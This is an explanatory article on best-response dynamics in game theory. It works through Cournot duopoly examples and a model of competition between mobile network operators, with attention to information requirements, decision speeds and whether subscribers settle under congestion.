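# Best-response dynamics under incomplete information, and the assumption that users decide faster than firms

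## What must a firm know to find an equilibrium, and what must it know to respond to its rivals?

In best-response dynamics, the players of a game repeatedly switch to the choice that is best for them given the others' latest choices. Economists use it to describe how competing firms might arrive at stable prices or quantities without working them out in advance. *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, published in 1838 by the French mathematician Cournot, describes two owners of mineral springs who adjust their sales to each other in this way. The process is of most interest when firms lack the information to calculate the outcome of their competition. In models of subscription markets, such as those for mobile networks, economists often defend it by assuming that users switch provider quickly, firms revise their prices slowly, and technology changes more slowly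 still.

### A market with two firms

A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player that depends on everyone's choices. For example, two firms sell the same product and choose their outputs, q₁ and q₂. The price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing, so firm 1's payoff is its profit, q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂). *Stochastic Dynamics in Game Theory* introduces the subject with a more general version, in which total output X sells at a price of a − bX per unit and each unit costs c to make.

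Firm 1's best response is the output that maximizes its profit for a given q₂. Selling an extra unit earns the current price but lowers the price of everything the firm already sells. The two effects cancel where the derivative of profit, 1 − 2q₁ − q₂, equals zero, which gives q₁ = (1 − q₂)/2. Firm 2's best response is likewise q₂ = (1 − q₁)/2.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. Here both equations hold only when q₁ = q₂ = 1/3, which gives a price of 1/3 and a profit of 1/9 for each firm. Each firm would earn more, 1/8, if both agreed to produce 1/4. But the best response to 1/4 is 3/8, and a firm that switched to 3/8 while its rival stayed at 1/4 would earn about 0.141.

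The firms can get close to 1/3 without solving for the equilibrium. Suppose both start at zero, and in every period each chooses the best response to its rival's output in the previous period. The third column below shows the profit each firm would make if its rival kept its output unchanged, and the fourth shows the profit it actually makes.

| Period | Output of each firm | Profit expected | Profit received |
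|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.1406 | 0.0938 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.0977 | 0.1172 |
| Limit | 0.3333 | 0.1111 | 0.1111 |

Each step halves the gap between output and 1/3 and flips its sign, because (1 − q)/2 − 1/3 = −(q − 1/3)/2. After ten periods the gap is about 0.0003. The firms misjudge each other in every period, and their mistakes shrink only because their outputs change less and less. In the first period, each expects to have the market to itself, and together they produce so much that the price falls to zero.

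### What it takes to compute the equilibrium

To go straight to its equilibrium output, a firm would have to know its rival's payoff function, because the equilibrium depends on both firms' best responses. If firm 2 has a cost of c per unit, with c below 1/2, its best response becomes (1 − c − q₁)/2, and the equilibrium moves to q₁ = (1 + c)/3 and q₂ = (1 − 2c)/3. Firm 1's equilibrium output now depends on firm 2's cost, which firm 1 may be unable to observe.

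A firm that knows the equilibrium still needs a reason to expect its rival to play it. In the costless market, 1/3 is firm 1's best output only if firm 2 also produces 1/3. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) gives the textbook reason to expect this, which is that the players' rationality and characteristics are common knowledge. Everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on, so each player can deduce what all the others will do.

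In the two-firm market, an output above 1/2 is never a best response, so a firm that knows its rival is rational knows the rival will produce no more than that. Its own best response is then at least 1/4. If it also knows that the rival has reasoned this far, it can rule out rival outputs below 1/4, and its own output should be no more than 3/8. One more round raises the lower limit to 5/16. These are the same numbers as in the table, but the firm reaches them by reasoning instead of trading. Each further round requires another level of knowledge about what the rival knows.

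Two players do not need every layer of common knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, proved that two players' expectations of each other form a Nash equilibrium if each knows the payoff functions, that the other is rational, and what the other expects. With three or more players, the conditions are stricter and include common knowledge of the expectations. Even in the two-player case, few firms could claim to know what a competitor expects of them.

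### What it takes to respond

To respond, firm 1 needs to know its own payoff function and firm 2's latest output, q₂. It does not need to know firm 2's cost, c, because its best response is (1 − q₂)/2 whatever c is, and c affects firm 1 only through q₂. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a process "uncoupled" when no player's adjustment depends on the other players' payoff functions. They remark that what other players do is much easier to observe than why they do it.

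Firm 1 may not even have to observe q₂, because it can compute its best response from the current price and its own output, both of which are in its own records. The price p is 1 − q₁ − q₂, so 1 − q₂ equals p + q₁, and the best response is (p + q₁)/2, the midpoint between the current price and the firm's current output.

The shortcut works only for a firm that knows how steeply the price falls as output rises. A firm's knowledge of "its own payoff function" has to include the demand curve, which not every firm knows. *No-regret Learning in Cournot Games* (2019) criticizes best-response dynamics for requiring a firm to know both its rivals' previous actions and the exact price function. A firm that does not know demand must first learn about it or adjust by some other rule.

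Hart and Mas-Colell studied smooth, continuous-time processes that are uncoupled, meaning that each player adjusts without using the other players' payoff functions. They proved that no such process leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium. They compare this with Aumann and Brandenburger's observation that if rational players know their own payoff functions and what the others are choosing, their choices already form an equilibrium. In general, the same information is not enough for players to reach an equilibrium, though firms in the linear two-firm market do reach one.

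### Two meanings of incomplete information

Game theorists use "incomplete information" for two different kinds of ignorance. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) defines it broadly, as a lack of full information about the rules of the game, which might include other players' payoff functions or even one's own. The obstacle to a theory of such games was an infinite regress. If two firms do not know each other's costs, firm 1's choice depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs, on what it thinks firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, and so on.

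Harsanyi ended the regress by giving each player a type, which includes its costs, its resources and what it knows. Chance draws the types from a joint probability distribution that every player knows, and each player sees only its own type. This leaves a more tractable kind of ignorance, called imperfect information, in which everyone knows the rules but nobody has seen all of the moves, which include chance's draw. Ohio State University's *Bayesian Games* lecture notes illustrate this with a player whose costs may be low or high.

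Suppose the two-firm market includes such a player. Firm 2's unit cost is 0 or 0.2 with equal probability, and firm 1 has no costs. Firm 1 responds to the average of what the two types would produce. In equilibrium it produces 0.367, while firm 2 produces 0.317 if its cost is low and 0.217 if it is high. Firm 1 does not need to know its rival's cost, but it must know the probabilities and trust firm 2 to make the same calculation. Best-response dynamics would lead to a different result. After seeing a low-cost rival sell 0.317, firm 1 would want to cut its output to 0.342, and if both firms kept responding, their outputs would converge to 1/3 each.

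In the looser meaning, a firm does not know demand or how its rivals will react, and there are no types or known odds. Ren, Park and van der Schaar (2012) use the term this way in *Entry and Spectrum Sharing Scheme Selection in Femtocell Markets*. They model an established wireless operator and an entrant, each of which chooses what fraction of users to serve. Their example of incomplete information is an operator that does not know how its competitor will respond to a change in its price or market share. They call best-response dynamics a reasonable route to equilibrium for operators without enough information to compute it.

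A firm that can compute its best response may also know enough to compute the equilibrium. When users' valuations of service quality are spread evenly, the incumbent's best response to an entrant with share λ is (Q − λg)/(2Q), where Q is the quality of the incumbent's service and g is the quality of the entrant's, which declines as the entrant's network fills up. (If the two qualities were equal and constant, this would reduce to (1 − λ)/2, the rule from the two-firm market.) An incumbent that can evaluate this formula for every λ already knows g. In this model, the entrant's revenue at any pair of shares depends only on g and the spread of valuations, so the incumbent could also work out the entrant's best response, and therefore the equilibrium. It still couldn't be sure that the entrant would choose its equilibrium share. This incumbent's reason to respond to its rival instead of computing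 the equilibrium is therefore doubt about the rival's behaviour more than missing data.

### Ways of updating

In the table, both firms revise their output simultaneously in every period. Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2021), in *Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Best Response Dynamics*, also consider a sequential version, in which the players take turns. Starting from zero, firm 1 moves to 0.5, firm 2 to 0.25, firm 1 to 0.375 and firm 2 to 0.3125. These are the same figures as in the table, but the market avoids the initial glut because each firm sees its rival's current output when it chooses. A firm's forecast of that output becomes wrong only when the rival next moves.

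Under partial adjustment, a player moves only part of the way from its present choice to its best response. If both firms move halfway each time, they produce 0.25, then 0.3125, then 0.328, approaching 1/3 from below. Partial adjustment can also describe a crowd of users in which only a fraction reconsider their choices in each period.

All of these rules use only the rivals' latest choices. *Some bidding games converging to their unique pure equilibrium* (2023) contrasts them with fictitious play, a much later alternative to Cournot's process in the theory of learning, in which each player responds to the average of all the others' past choices. From the same start, the firms produce 0.5, 0.375, 0.354 and 0.346. Their outputs settle sooner than under simultaneous responses, but the last stretch is slow because the zero from the opening period stays in the average permanently. Wu and colleagues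 point out that, in games with finitely many strategies, fictitious play is equivalent to partial adjustment with a step of 1/k in period k, so the players respond less to new choices as play continues.

### Cournot's springs

The original process is sequential. Cournot supposes that two springs of identical quality supply the same market, so both sell at one price, and that there are no production costs. Each proprietor independently seeks the largest income, a restriction Cournot calls "very essential". A proprietor cannot directly influence the other's sales, so he can only take them as given and adjust his price to reach the level of sales that suits him best.

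Cournot then draws a curve of each proprietor's best responses and traces the path between the curves with a dotted line. The first proprietor picks a level of sales, the second chooses the most profitable level in response, and the first revises. The line descends in steps to the point where the curves cross. If either proprietor leaves that point, "misled as to his true interest", a series of ever smaller reactions brings him back.

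The steps would lead away from the crossing if the curves' positions were reversed, but Cournot rules this out by comparing their endpoints. To drive the first proprietor out of the market, the second would have to sell enough to bring the price to zero, which is necessarily more than it would choose to sell if it were alone. In the linear example, the two quantities are 1 and 1/2. This argument is for two producers, and adding more raises further difficulties.

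Cournot also saw that a best response can be short-sighted. Two proprietors who shared the monopoly output would both earn more than in equilibrium, yet either could gain for a while by selling a different amount, until the other reacted and he was punished for the "mistake". With the numbers used here, a firm that raises its output from 1/4 to 3/8 increases its profit from 0.125 to 0.141, but its profit falls to 0.117 once its rival responds with 5/16. Cournot thought only a formal agreement could hold the two at the shared monopoly output.

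Later economists criticised this account for decades, asking why rational owners would keep treating each other's sales as fixed when experience kept contradicting them. Streb (2015), in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, argues that these critics misread Cournot as describing people who know the model and fail to solve it. Streb draws on two interpretations of equilibrium from John Nash's 1950 doctoral thesis. In the first, players know the structure of the game and use its solution to predict each other. In the second, which Nash called "mass action", players don't know the structure and adjust their strategies towards higher payoffs. According to Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, neither interpretation appears in anything else Nash published, which may help explain why the dispute lasted.

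Streb finds an early version of the second reading in Cournot's treatment of monopoly, where a seller who cannot observe the demand curve still finds the best price by using the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. The duopoly chapter is harder to classify because Cournot never says there what the two proprietors know about each other. He also doesn't say how long a step lasts. Sales in that chapter depend only on the current price, so buyers have always finished adjusting by the time the other proprietor responds.

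## How do different decision speeds justify best-response adjustment?

Cournot did not specify how long a step lasts. Ren and colleagues give rough durations for both users' and operators' decisions in their model of a mobile market, and use the differences to justify best responses. The entrant in the model would sell its service through femtocells, which are small base stations for the home. The incumbent has so much capacity that its quality does not depend on how many users it has, whereas the entrant's does.

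### Users, prices and technology

Users reconsider their subscriptions every few days or weeks, as they might on a pay-as-you-go plan, and pay nothing to switch. Operators change their prices every several months or years. The entrant also chooses a technology, meaning how it divides radio spectrum between its femtocells and its ordinary masts. Under the "split" scheme, the femtocells have their own frequencies. Under the "common" scheme, they share the masts' frequencies and suffer interference. This choice lasts for several years because manufacturers have to build the network equipment and home devices for one scheme or the other, which makes the technology hard to replace.

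Ren and colleagues solve the model from the fastest decision to the slowest. They first find the market shares at which no user wants to switch, for each pair of prices. They then look for an equilibrium between the operators, counting only the revenue each earns once users have settled. Finally, the entrant compares its equilibrium revenue under each technology with that technology's cost, and stays out if none is profitable. Each step relies on timescale separation, the assumption that one group's decisions settle before another group's change appreciably.

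Other models of wireless markets have the same layers. *Multi-layer Game-Theoretical Analysis of Wireless Markets with Market Segmentation* (Fortetsanakis and Papadopouli, 2019) represents network traffic by its long-run averages when users choose a provider, and users by their equilibrium when providers choose prices.

### From shares to prices

A user with valuation α gets utility αq − p from an operator with quality q and price p, and zero without a subscription. Valuations differ between users. The incumbent's quality is q₁, and the entrant's is g(λ₂), where λ₂ is the fraction of all users who subscribe to the entrant. Ren and colleagues assume that g is always below q₁.

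When both operators have customers, the users who value quality most choose the incumbent, those in the middle choose the entrant, and the rest don't subscribe. Two borderline users therefore determine the prices. Let F(α) be the fraction of users with valuations below α, and let F⁻¹ be its inverse. If the incumbent's share is λ₁ and the entrant's is λ₂, the user on the border between the two operators has valuation F⁻¹(1 − λ₁), and the user on the border between the entrant and not subscribing has valuation F⁻¹(1 − λ₁ − λ₂).

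The second of these users must get zero utility from the entrant, which gives the entrant's price:

p₂ = F⁻¹(1 − λ₁ − λ₂) g(λ₂)

The first must be indifferent between the operators, so the incumbent can charge the entrant's price plus whatever the extra quality is worth to that user:

p₁ = F⁻¹(1 − λ₁) [q₁ − g(λ₂)] + F⁻¹(1 − λ₁ − λ₂) g(λ₂)

If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then F⁻¹(x) = x, and the prices become p₂ = (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)g(λ₂) and p₁ = (1 − λ₁)q₁ − λ₂g(λ₂).

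### Why the operators choose shares

Mobile operators post prices, so price competition would be the natural way to model them. The difficulty is that the formulas above run only one way. To go from prices to shares with evenly spread valuations, one has to solve

λ₂ = (p₁ − p₂)/(q₁ − g(λ₂)) − p₂/g(λ₂),

which has λ₂ on both sides, because the entrant's share depends on its quality and its quality depends on its share. There is always exactly one solution, but in general no simple formula for it, so it is hard to say how an operator's revenue varies with its price.

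Ren, Park and van der Schaar (2010) had already set out both forms of competition and run into this problem in *User Subscription, Revenue Maximization, and Competition in Communications Markets*. They showed that in any price equilibrium the entrant must charge less per unit of quality than the incumbent, but they could not find a simple condition on g that guarantees such an equilibrium exists. They did find one for market-share competition, in which each operator chooses its share and prices adjust to produce the chosen shares.

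In *Pricing in Heterogeneous Wireless Networks*, Rose, Belmega and colleagues (2014) keep prices as the providers' choice and accept a weaker result. Each provider takes its rivals' prices as fixed, predicts which choices users would settle on at each price it might charge, and picks the most profitable price. To prove that a price equilibrium exists, they have to assume that a small change in one provider's price never makes another's best price jump. They support this assumption with a conjecture, for which they sketch a proof, that users' settled choices vary smoothly with prices.

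Having firms choose market shares instead of prices makes the mathematics easier but changes the result. Ren and colleagues mention the textbook case of identical firms, which earn no profit when they compete on price and a positive profit when they compete on quantity. The difference is nearly as large in their own market. Suppose q₁ is 1.687 and the entrant's quality stays at 1.633 however many users it has, so that both games have exact solutions. In the market-share game, the incumbent charges 0.574 and the entrant 0.539. In the price game, they charge 0.036 and 0.017, because their services are so similar that each can take many of the other's customers by charging slightly less. Even if best responses are justified in the market-share game, that is little evidence of where operators who compete on price would end up.

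### The best responses and where they lead

Production costs nothing in the model, so each operator maximizes its share times its price. For the incumbent this is λ₁[(1 − λ₁)q₁ − λ₂g(λ₂)], which is highest at the best response given earlier:

λ₁ = [q₁ − λ₂g(λ₂)]/(2q₁).

To get the entrant's rule, Ren and colleagues let its quality fall in a straight line, g(λ₂) = m − cλ₂, where m is its quality with an empty network and c is the rate of decline. Its revenue is then λ₂(1 − λ₁ − λ₂)(m − cλ₂). Setting the derivative to zero gives a quadratic equation, and the smaller root is the maximum:

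λ₂ = [m + c(1 − λ₁) − √(m² + c²(1 − λ₁)² − cm(1 − λ₁))]/(3c)

As c approaches zero, this becomes (1 − λ₁)/2, the rule from the linear two-firm market.

For their numerical example, Ren and colleagues estimate average download speeds in a market where the incumbent has three times the entrant's bandwidth. They set q₁ at 1.687, which is within 2% of their estimates at any number of subscribers. For an entrant using the split scheme, the best-fitting line is g = 1.633 − 0.088λ₂. The table starts with both operators at shares of zero. It assumes that valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that each operator responds to the other's share in the previous round. At the prices shown, users would settle at the chosen shares.

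| Round | Incumbent's share | Entrant's share | Incumbent's price | Entrant's price | Incumbent's revenue | Entrant's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.493 | 0.060 | 0.011 | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.268 | 0.248 | 0.835 | 0.780 | 0.224 | 0.194 |
| 3 | 0.381 | 0.362 | 0.463 | 0.410 | 0.177 | 0.149 |
| 4 | 0.328 | 0.307 | 0.641 | 0.587 | 0.210 | 0.180 |
| 5 | 0.354 | 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.502 | 0.197 | 0.167 |
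| Limit | 0.346 | 0.324 | 0.583 | 0.529 | 0.202 | 0.172 |

In the first round, each operator plans for an empty market. Together they aim to serve 99% of users, including people who barely value the service, and prices collapse. They then cut back too far, and in round 2 both earn more than they will in equilibrium. Each error is a little under half the size of the one before. By round 8, both shares are within 0.001 of equilibrium, where about a third of users have no subscription.

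An entrant would more plausibly arrive when the incumbent already serves half the market, which is the incumbent's best share when it is alone. If the operators then take turns adjusting, the entrant moves to 0.248, the incumbent to 0.381, the entrant to 0.307 and the incumbent to 0.354. The shares approach the same limit without the initial collapse.

### Prices inside a round

The argument from decision speeds has a gap when firms take turns. Before entry, the incumbent charges 0.844 and serves half the market. When the entrant takes a share of 0.248, the incumbent's share stays at 0.5 because it is not yet the incumbent's turn to revise it. But to keep half the users, the incumbent would now have to lower its price to 0.443, while the entrant charges 0.406.

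If the incumbent left its price at 0.844 instead, it would lose every customer. Even the user with the highest valuation would get a utility of 0.843 from the incumbent and about 1.16 from the entrant, after allowing for the crowding caused by everyone switching.

To hold its share fixed, the incumbent therefore has to cut its price by almost half as soon as a rival appears. In each round, both prices have to reach the levels that produce the chosen shares, and users have to settle at those prices, before either operator reconsiders its share. Ren and colleagues describe prices as the slow variable, determined by the operators' desired shares, but they do not model how operators find the right prices or how long that takes. For an operator that sets a price and leaves it for a year, it would be more natural to assume that the rival will hold its price steady, and that assumption gives the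 price game again.

### What the speeds contribute

If users settle quickly, each pair of shares gives each operator a definite revenue. Otherwise, revenue would also depend on how far users had adjusted, so the best response to a share of 0.307, for example, would not be well defined.

For example, suppose the operators have just moved from round 4 to round 5 of the table, and users still judge the entrant's service by its round 4 quality. In the first few days or weeks, the incumbent has 0.336 of the market instead of 0.354, so its revenue is about 5% below the figure in the table, while the entrant's is about 6% above. If users settle within a couple of months and prices last for two years, the operators can reasonably ignore these differences. The argument assumes that users settle, but they may not if the entrant's quality falls too quickly as it gains customers.

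Technology is long-lived, so the operators have time to get close to equilibrium before the market changes. After five rounds, the shares in the table are within 3% of the limit and the prices within about 5%. Five rounds take two and a half years if operators revise every six months, but ten years if they revise every two years. Both intervals fit the description "several months or years", but ten years could be longer than the technology lasts.

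This matters for the entrant's decision because Ren and colleagues have it choose a technology by its equilibrium revenue. Under the split scheme, that revenue is 0.172 per period. But if the entrant joins a market where the incumbent serves half of all users, and the operators take turns revising, its revenue averages only 0.147 over the first five revisions. If the technology cost 0.16 per period and lasted only those five revisions, entry would look profitable but lose money. An even smaller difference in revenue can determine which technology the entrant chooses. Under the common scheme, where g = 1.611 − 0.129λ₂, its equilibrium revenue is 0.165, so it should prefer that scheme if it is cheaper by more than about 0.006 per period.

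The shares converge because each operator reacts to a change in its rival's share with a smaller change in the opposite direction, not because users decide faster than firms. Near the limit, an extra 0.01 for the entrant lowers the incumbent's best response by about 0.0047, and an extra 0.01 for the incumbent lowers the entrant's by about 0.0049. The figures in the table would be the same however long a round lasted, as long as users had settled. Ren and colleagues prove that, with evenly spread valuations and a straight-line decline in quality, this game has a single equilibrium and best responses always reach it. Their proof does not involve the length of a round either. Other games need their own conditions.

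The argument about speeds was a later addition. Ren, Park and van der Schaar (2010), in *Subscription Dynamics and Competition in Communications Markets*, ran the same kind of iteration for an incumbent with a quality of 2 and an entrant whose quality starts at 1. The shares settled at the same values from every starting point they tried. They presented the iteration only as a way to find an equilibrium, and did not compare the speeds of users, prices and technology.

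The difference in speeds also doesn't give the operators a reason to be short-sighted. An operator can sensibly treat its rival's share as fixed if it cares only about revenue before the rival reacts. But if technology outlasts many price changes, then for an operator planning over the life of its network, most of that time will come after the rival reacts.

At the equilibrium in the table, the incumbent earns 0.202. If it raised its share to 0.45, its revenue would first fall to 0.184, then rise to 0.220 once the entrant cut back in response. So if the operators have enough time for their best responses to converge, a patient operator also has enough time to profit by departing from its best response.

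A firm may choose how quickly it adjusts for strategic reasons. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) analyses competing firms that choose how fast their pricing algorithms learn. Under some conditions, a firm chooses slow learning mainly to avoid prompting its rival to adjust faster, and under others, to prolong a period of high prices. Slow price adjustment is therefore weak evidence that a firm is ignoring its rivals' reactions.

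### What each operator has to know

The formulas show what information operators need to choose best responses when they cannot compute the equilibrium. The entrant needs the incumbent's share, along with m and c, which describe its own network. It doesn't need q₁, because its price depends on a user choosing between the entrant and no subscription.

The incumbent's price depends on a user who is comparing the two services, so its best response includes the entrant's quality, m − cλ₂. The incumbent therefore can't calculate its best response from the entrant's share alone.

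Getting that quality wrong would not necessarily keep the shares from settling, but it would change where they settle. Suppose the incumbent believes the entrant's quality is 1 at every share, when it is about 1.6. If both operators keep responding, they settle at shares of 0.414 and 0.291 instead of 0.346 and 0.324. The incumbent is not playing a true best response at those shares.

Both operators also have to know how users' valuations are distributed. The response formulas above hold only if valuations are spread evenly from zero to some maximum. The formulas don't depend on the maximum, but an operator needs to know it to turn a share into a price. Ren and colleagues suggest that the entrant could learn the distribution from market surveys and data mining, but give no details. In simulations, Fortetsanakis and Papadopouli found that a provider with more detailed knowledge of the different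 groups of users earned significantly more, although the advantage shrank when every provider had such knowledge.

The incumbent that misjudges its rival does have a way to discover its mistake. At shares of 0.414 and 0.291 it would expect to be able to charge 0.70, but the price that actually keeps its share is 0.52. The difference tells it how good the entrant's service is. It doesn't even have to work out the entrant's quality, because with evenly spread valuations the price equation gives λ₂g(λ₂) = (1 − λ₁)q₁ − p₁. Substituting this into the incumbent's best response leaves

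new λ₁ = (λ₁ + p₁/q₁)/2,

where λ₁ and p₁ on the right are its current share and price. This is the midpoint rule from the linear two-firm market, with the price divided by the incumbent's quality. At the mistaken resting point it gives 0.361, and from there the operators would go on to the true equilibrium.

An incumbent using this rule fits the verbal defence well, because it can respond correctly even though it does not know g and so cannot compute the equilibrium. The speed of users also matters here because the rule is accurate only if the incumbent measures its share after users have settled. In the first days of round 5, when the incumbent has 0.336 of the market, the rule would have it move to 0.333, but its best response is 0.342. The rule also depends on evenly spread valuations. With any other distribution, the effect of the incumbent's share on its own price generally depends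 on the entrant's quality, which the incumbent would have to learn separately.

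## When do users settle after a price change?

In choosing its best response, each operator counts only the revenue it would earn after users finish reacting to a price change. Whether users finish, and how many periods they need, depends on how they make decisions. Ren and colleagues work this out first for an entrant without competitors and then for the market with two operators.

### The rule users follow

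Take a single firm that charges a price p and whose quality g(x) falls as its share of users, x, rises. A user with valuation α wants to subscribe if αg(x) is at least p. But this period's quality depends on how many other people subscribe this period, which no user knows in advance. Ren and colleagues assume that everyone expects the previous period's quality. Users with valuations of at least p/g(x) then subscribe, and because F gives the fraction of users below any valuation,

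next share = 1 − F(p/g(x)).

Each user chooses a best response to what the others did in the previous period, so the users go through the same kind of process as the operators. A period is the length of a pay-as-you-go plan, which in Ren and colleagues' example could be a day, a week or a month.

Suppose the price is 0.4, valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and quality is g = 1.2 − 0.4x, where x is the share of users who subscribe. With no subscribers, quality is 1.2, so everyone with a valuation above 1/3 joins and the share jumps to 0.667. Crowding lowers quality to 0.933, and users with valuations below 0.429 leave. After a few smaller corrections, the share settles at 0.586.

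If quality falls three times as fast, with g = 1.2 − 1.2x, the same two-thirds of users join in the first period, but quality drops to 0.4. At that quality, no user finds the service worth its price, so they all leave. Quality then recovers, and two-thirds of users come back. Ren and colleagues simulate both cases. The table also shows what happens if only half of the users reconsider in each period.

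| Period | g = 1.2 − 0.4x, all reconsider | g = 1.2 − 0.4x, half reconsider | g = 1.2 − 1.2x, all reconsider | g = 1.2 − 1.2x, half reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.571 | 0.479 | 0 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0.588 | 0.541 | 0.667 | 0.423 |
| 4 | 0.585 | 0.567 | 0 | 0.423 |
| Limit | 0.586 | 0.586 | none | 0.423 |

### One settled share, whether or not users reach it

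A share of users is settled when the rule returns that same share. There is always exactly one settled share. More crowding never attracts users, so the next share never rises as the current share, x, rises. The next share minus x therefore keeps falling as x goes from 0 to 1. This difference is zero or above when x is 0 and zero or below when x is 1, so it equals zero exactly once. With the steeper decline in quality, the settled share is 0.423, although users who all reconsider together never reach it from an empty network.

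*Discrete Choice under Congestion* (Bhattacharya and Makiranta, 2026) extends this beyond a single firm, proving that there is exactly one set of settled shares for any number of options. The main condition is that when users shift towards some group of options, none of those options becomes more attractive relative to any option outside the group. Suppose there were two sets of settled shares. The options with larger shares in the second set would be no more attractive there, relative to the rest, than in the first. Users would have no reason to move towards them, so their combined share could not be larger, which is a contradiction.

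The theorem covers the market with two operators, and would still cover it if the incumbent's quality also fell with crowding. It holds however strongly users react. But Bhattacharya and Makiranta assume that users anticipate the shares correctly, so their result does not show that users who rely on last period's quality will ever settle.

### How fast quality can fall

To find out when users do settle, suppose the current share rises slightly. Quality falls by a proportion −g′/g for each unit of extra share, where g′ is the slope of g. The valuation of the borderline user, p/g, rises by the same proportion. How many users leave depends on how many have valuations near the border. If f is the density of valuations, a 1% rise in a borderline valuation α loses the firm αf(α) percent of all users. Let K be the largest value of αf(α). An extra 0.01 of share today then reduces the next share by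 at most 0.01 × K × (−g′/g).

Ren and colleagues' condition is that −g′/g stays below 1/K at every share. A change in the current share then causes a smaller change in the next share. This makes the rule a contraction, which means each step brings any two starting shares closer by at least a fixed proportion, so users reach the settled share from any starting point and at any price.

With evenly spread valuations, K is 1. For g = 1.2 − 0.4x, the ratio −g′/g is at most 0.5, so the condition holds. For g = 1.2 − 1.2x, the ratio is 1/(1 − x), which is at least 1 and grows without limit as x approaches 1.

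The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Ren and colleagues mention that when g = 1 − 0.9x, their simulations settle at a wide range of prices even though the condition fails. Tracking the fraction of users without a subscription, n = 1 − x, shows that they must in fact settle at every price. For a straight-line decline g = m − cx and evenly spread valuations, the next value of n is p/(m − c + cn), or 1 if that is smaller. A small proportional rise in n raises quality, and therefore lowers the next n, by at most c/m times that proportion. If c is below m, meaning the service would still have some quality with everyone subscribed, proportional differences keep shrinking.

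In the example that alternates for ever, c equals m, which is just outside Ren and colleagues' assumption that quality is always positive. The next n is 1/(3n), so applying the rule twice returns the original n. A user share that starts at 0.4 goes to 0.444 and back, so even a small disturbance never dies out.

If quality declines along a curve rather than a straight line as more users subscribe, the share of subscribers can fail to settle. Let x be the settled share and g the quality at that share. With evenly spread valuations, an extra 0.01 of share near x reduces the next share by 0.01 × (1 − x) × (−g′/g). If half of all users subscribe, the share fails to settle when one more percentage point of users lowers quality by more than 2%. This could easily happen in a network that works well until half of all users subscribe and then deteriorates sharply.

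### When only some users reconsider

Users overshoot because they all act at once on the same old information. If only a fraction ε of them reconsider in each period, the rule becomes

next share = (1 − ε)x + ε[1 − F(p/g(x))].

The settled share is the same but easier to reach. Ren and colleagues show that −g′/g now only has to stay below 1/(εK). They call this a trade-off because a smaller ε makes convergence more certain but slower.

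Shares often settle fastest when only a fraction ε of users reconsider each period. Suppose that when everyone reconsiders, an extra 0.01 of share near the settled point reduces the next share by 0.01s. Each period then multiplies a small gap from the settled point by −s. If only a fraction ε reconsider, each period multiplies the gap by 1 − ε(1 + s). Shares that start nearby settle if ε is below 2/(1 + s), and they settle fastest when ε is 1/(1 + s), because users then move just far enough to close the gap.

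For g = 1.2 − 1.2x, s is exactly 1, so having half the users reconsider is ideal. The market then settles within three periods instead of cycling endlessly. For g = 1.2 − 0.4x, s is only 0.17. Partial adjustment still speeds up settling slightly if more than 71% of users reconsider, but slows it down if only half do. With half reconsidering, the share after four periods is 0.567, compared with 0.585 when everyone reconsiders. In general, partial adjustment is faster than full adjustment when ε is above (1 − s)/(1 + s), and it helps most where users overreact.

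Fortetsanakis and Papadopouli let users reconsider continuously. With a single congested firm, continuous adjustment cannot overshoot, because the firm's share moves towards its target and stops when it gets there. But their model has several providers, and they give no condition under which it settles. They find the settled shares by running the model from an even split of users.

But gradual adjustment is not a cure for every degree of congestion. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, study commuters who choose between two roads on which delays grow in proportion to traffic. Commuters follow a standard learning rule called multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts them away from the road that was slower last time. If x is the fraction on the first road and b is its settled value, the next fraction is

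x / [x + (1 − x)e^{a(x − b)}],

where a combines the total amount of traffic with the speed of learning. Near b, each period multiplies a small gap by 1 − ab(1 − b). When the settled split is even, traffic therefore settles only if a is below 8. At a = 10, the first road alternates between about 14% and 86% of commuters.

With little traffic, commuters always settle, according to *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021). Enough traffic makes their split between routes unstable, however slowly they learn. Chotibut and colleagues prove that if the settled split is uneven, still more traffic makes the pattern chaotic. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) cites work in which complex behaviour persists even when commuters learn at different rates.

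In Chotibut and colleagues' model, the average split over time equals the settled split even when traffic never settles. An operator could not assume the same of subscribers. In the cycle between 0 and 0.667, their share averages 0.333, well below the settled share of 0.423.

### Switching costs and network effects

So far, users have been able to join and leave without fees or trouble. Suppose instead that either step lowers a user's payoff by 0.1. A subscriber then stays unless the service is worth at least 0.1 less than its price, and a non-subscriber joins only if it is worth at least 0.1 more. Users between these limits keep doing what they did before.

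With a price of 0.4 and g = 1.2 − 1.2x, this stops the cycle. From an empty network, the share goes to 0.583, then to 0.4, and stays there. But a share that starts at 0.6 stops at 0.375, and one that starts at 0.5 doesn't move. Every share between about 0.355 and 0.5 is now settled, so revenue at this price can be anywhere from 0.142 to 0.2, depending on the market's history. If switching costs more than anyone could gain from the service, every share is settled.

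Ren and colleagues leave switching costs out of their main model because, with them, market shares could settle at several different values, which would make the operators' problem intractable. They add that the omission suits markets in which devices can change provider in real time. It suits long contracts less well, since an operator would need to know where users started, as well as its rival's share, to work out its best response.

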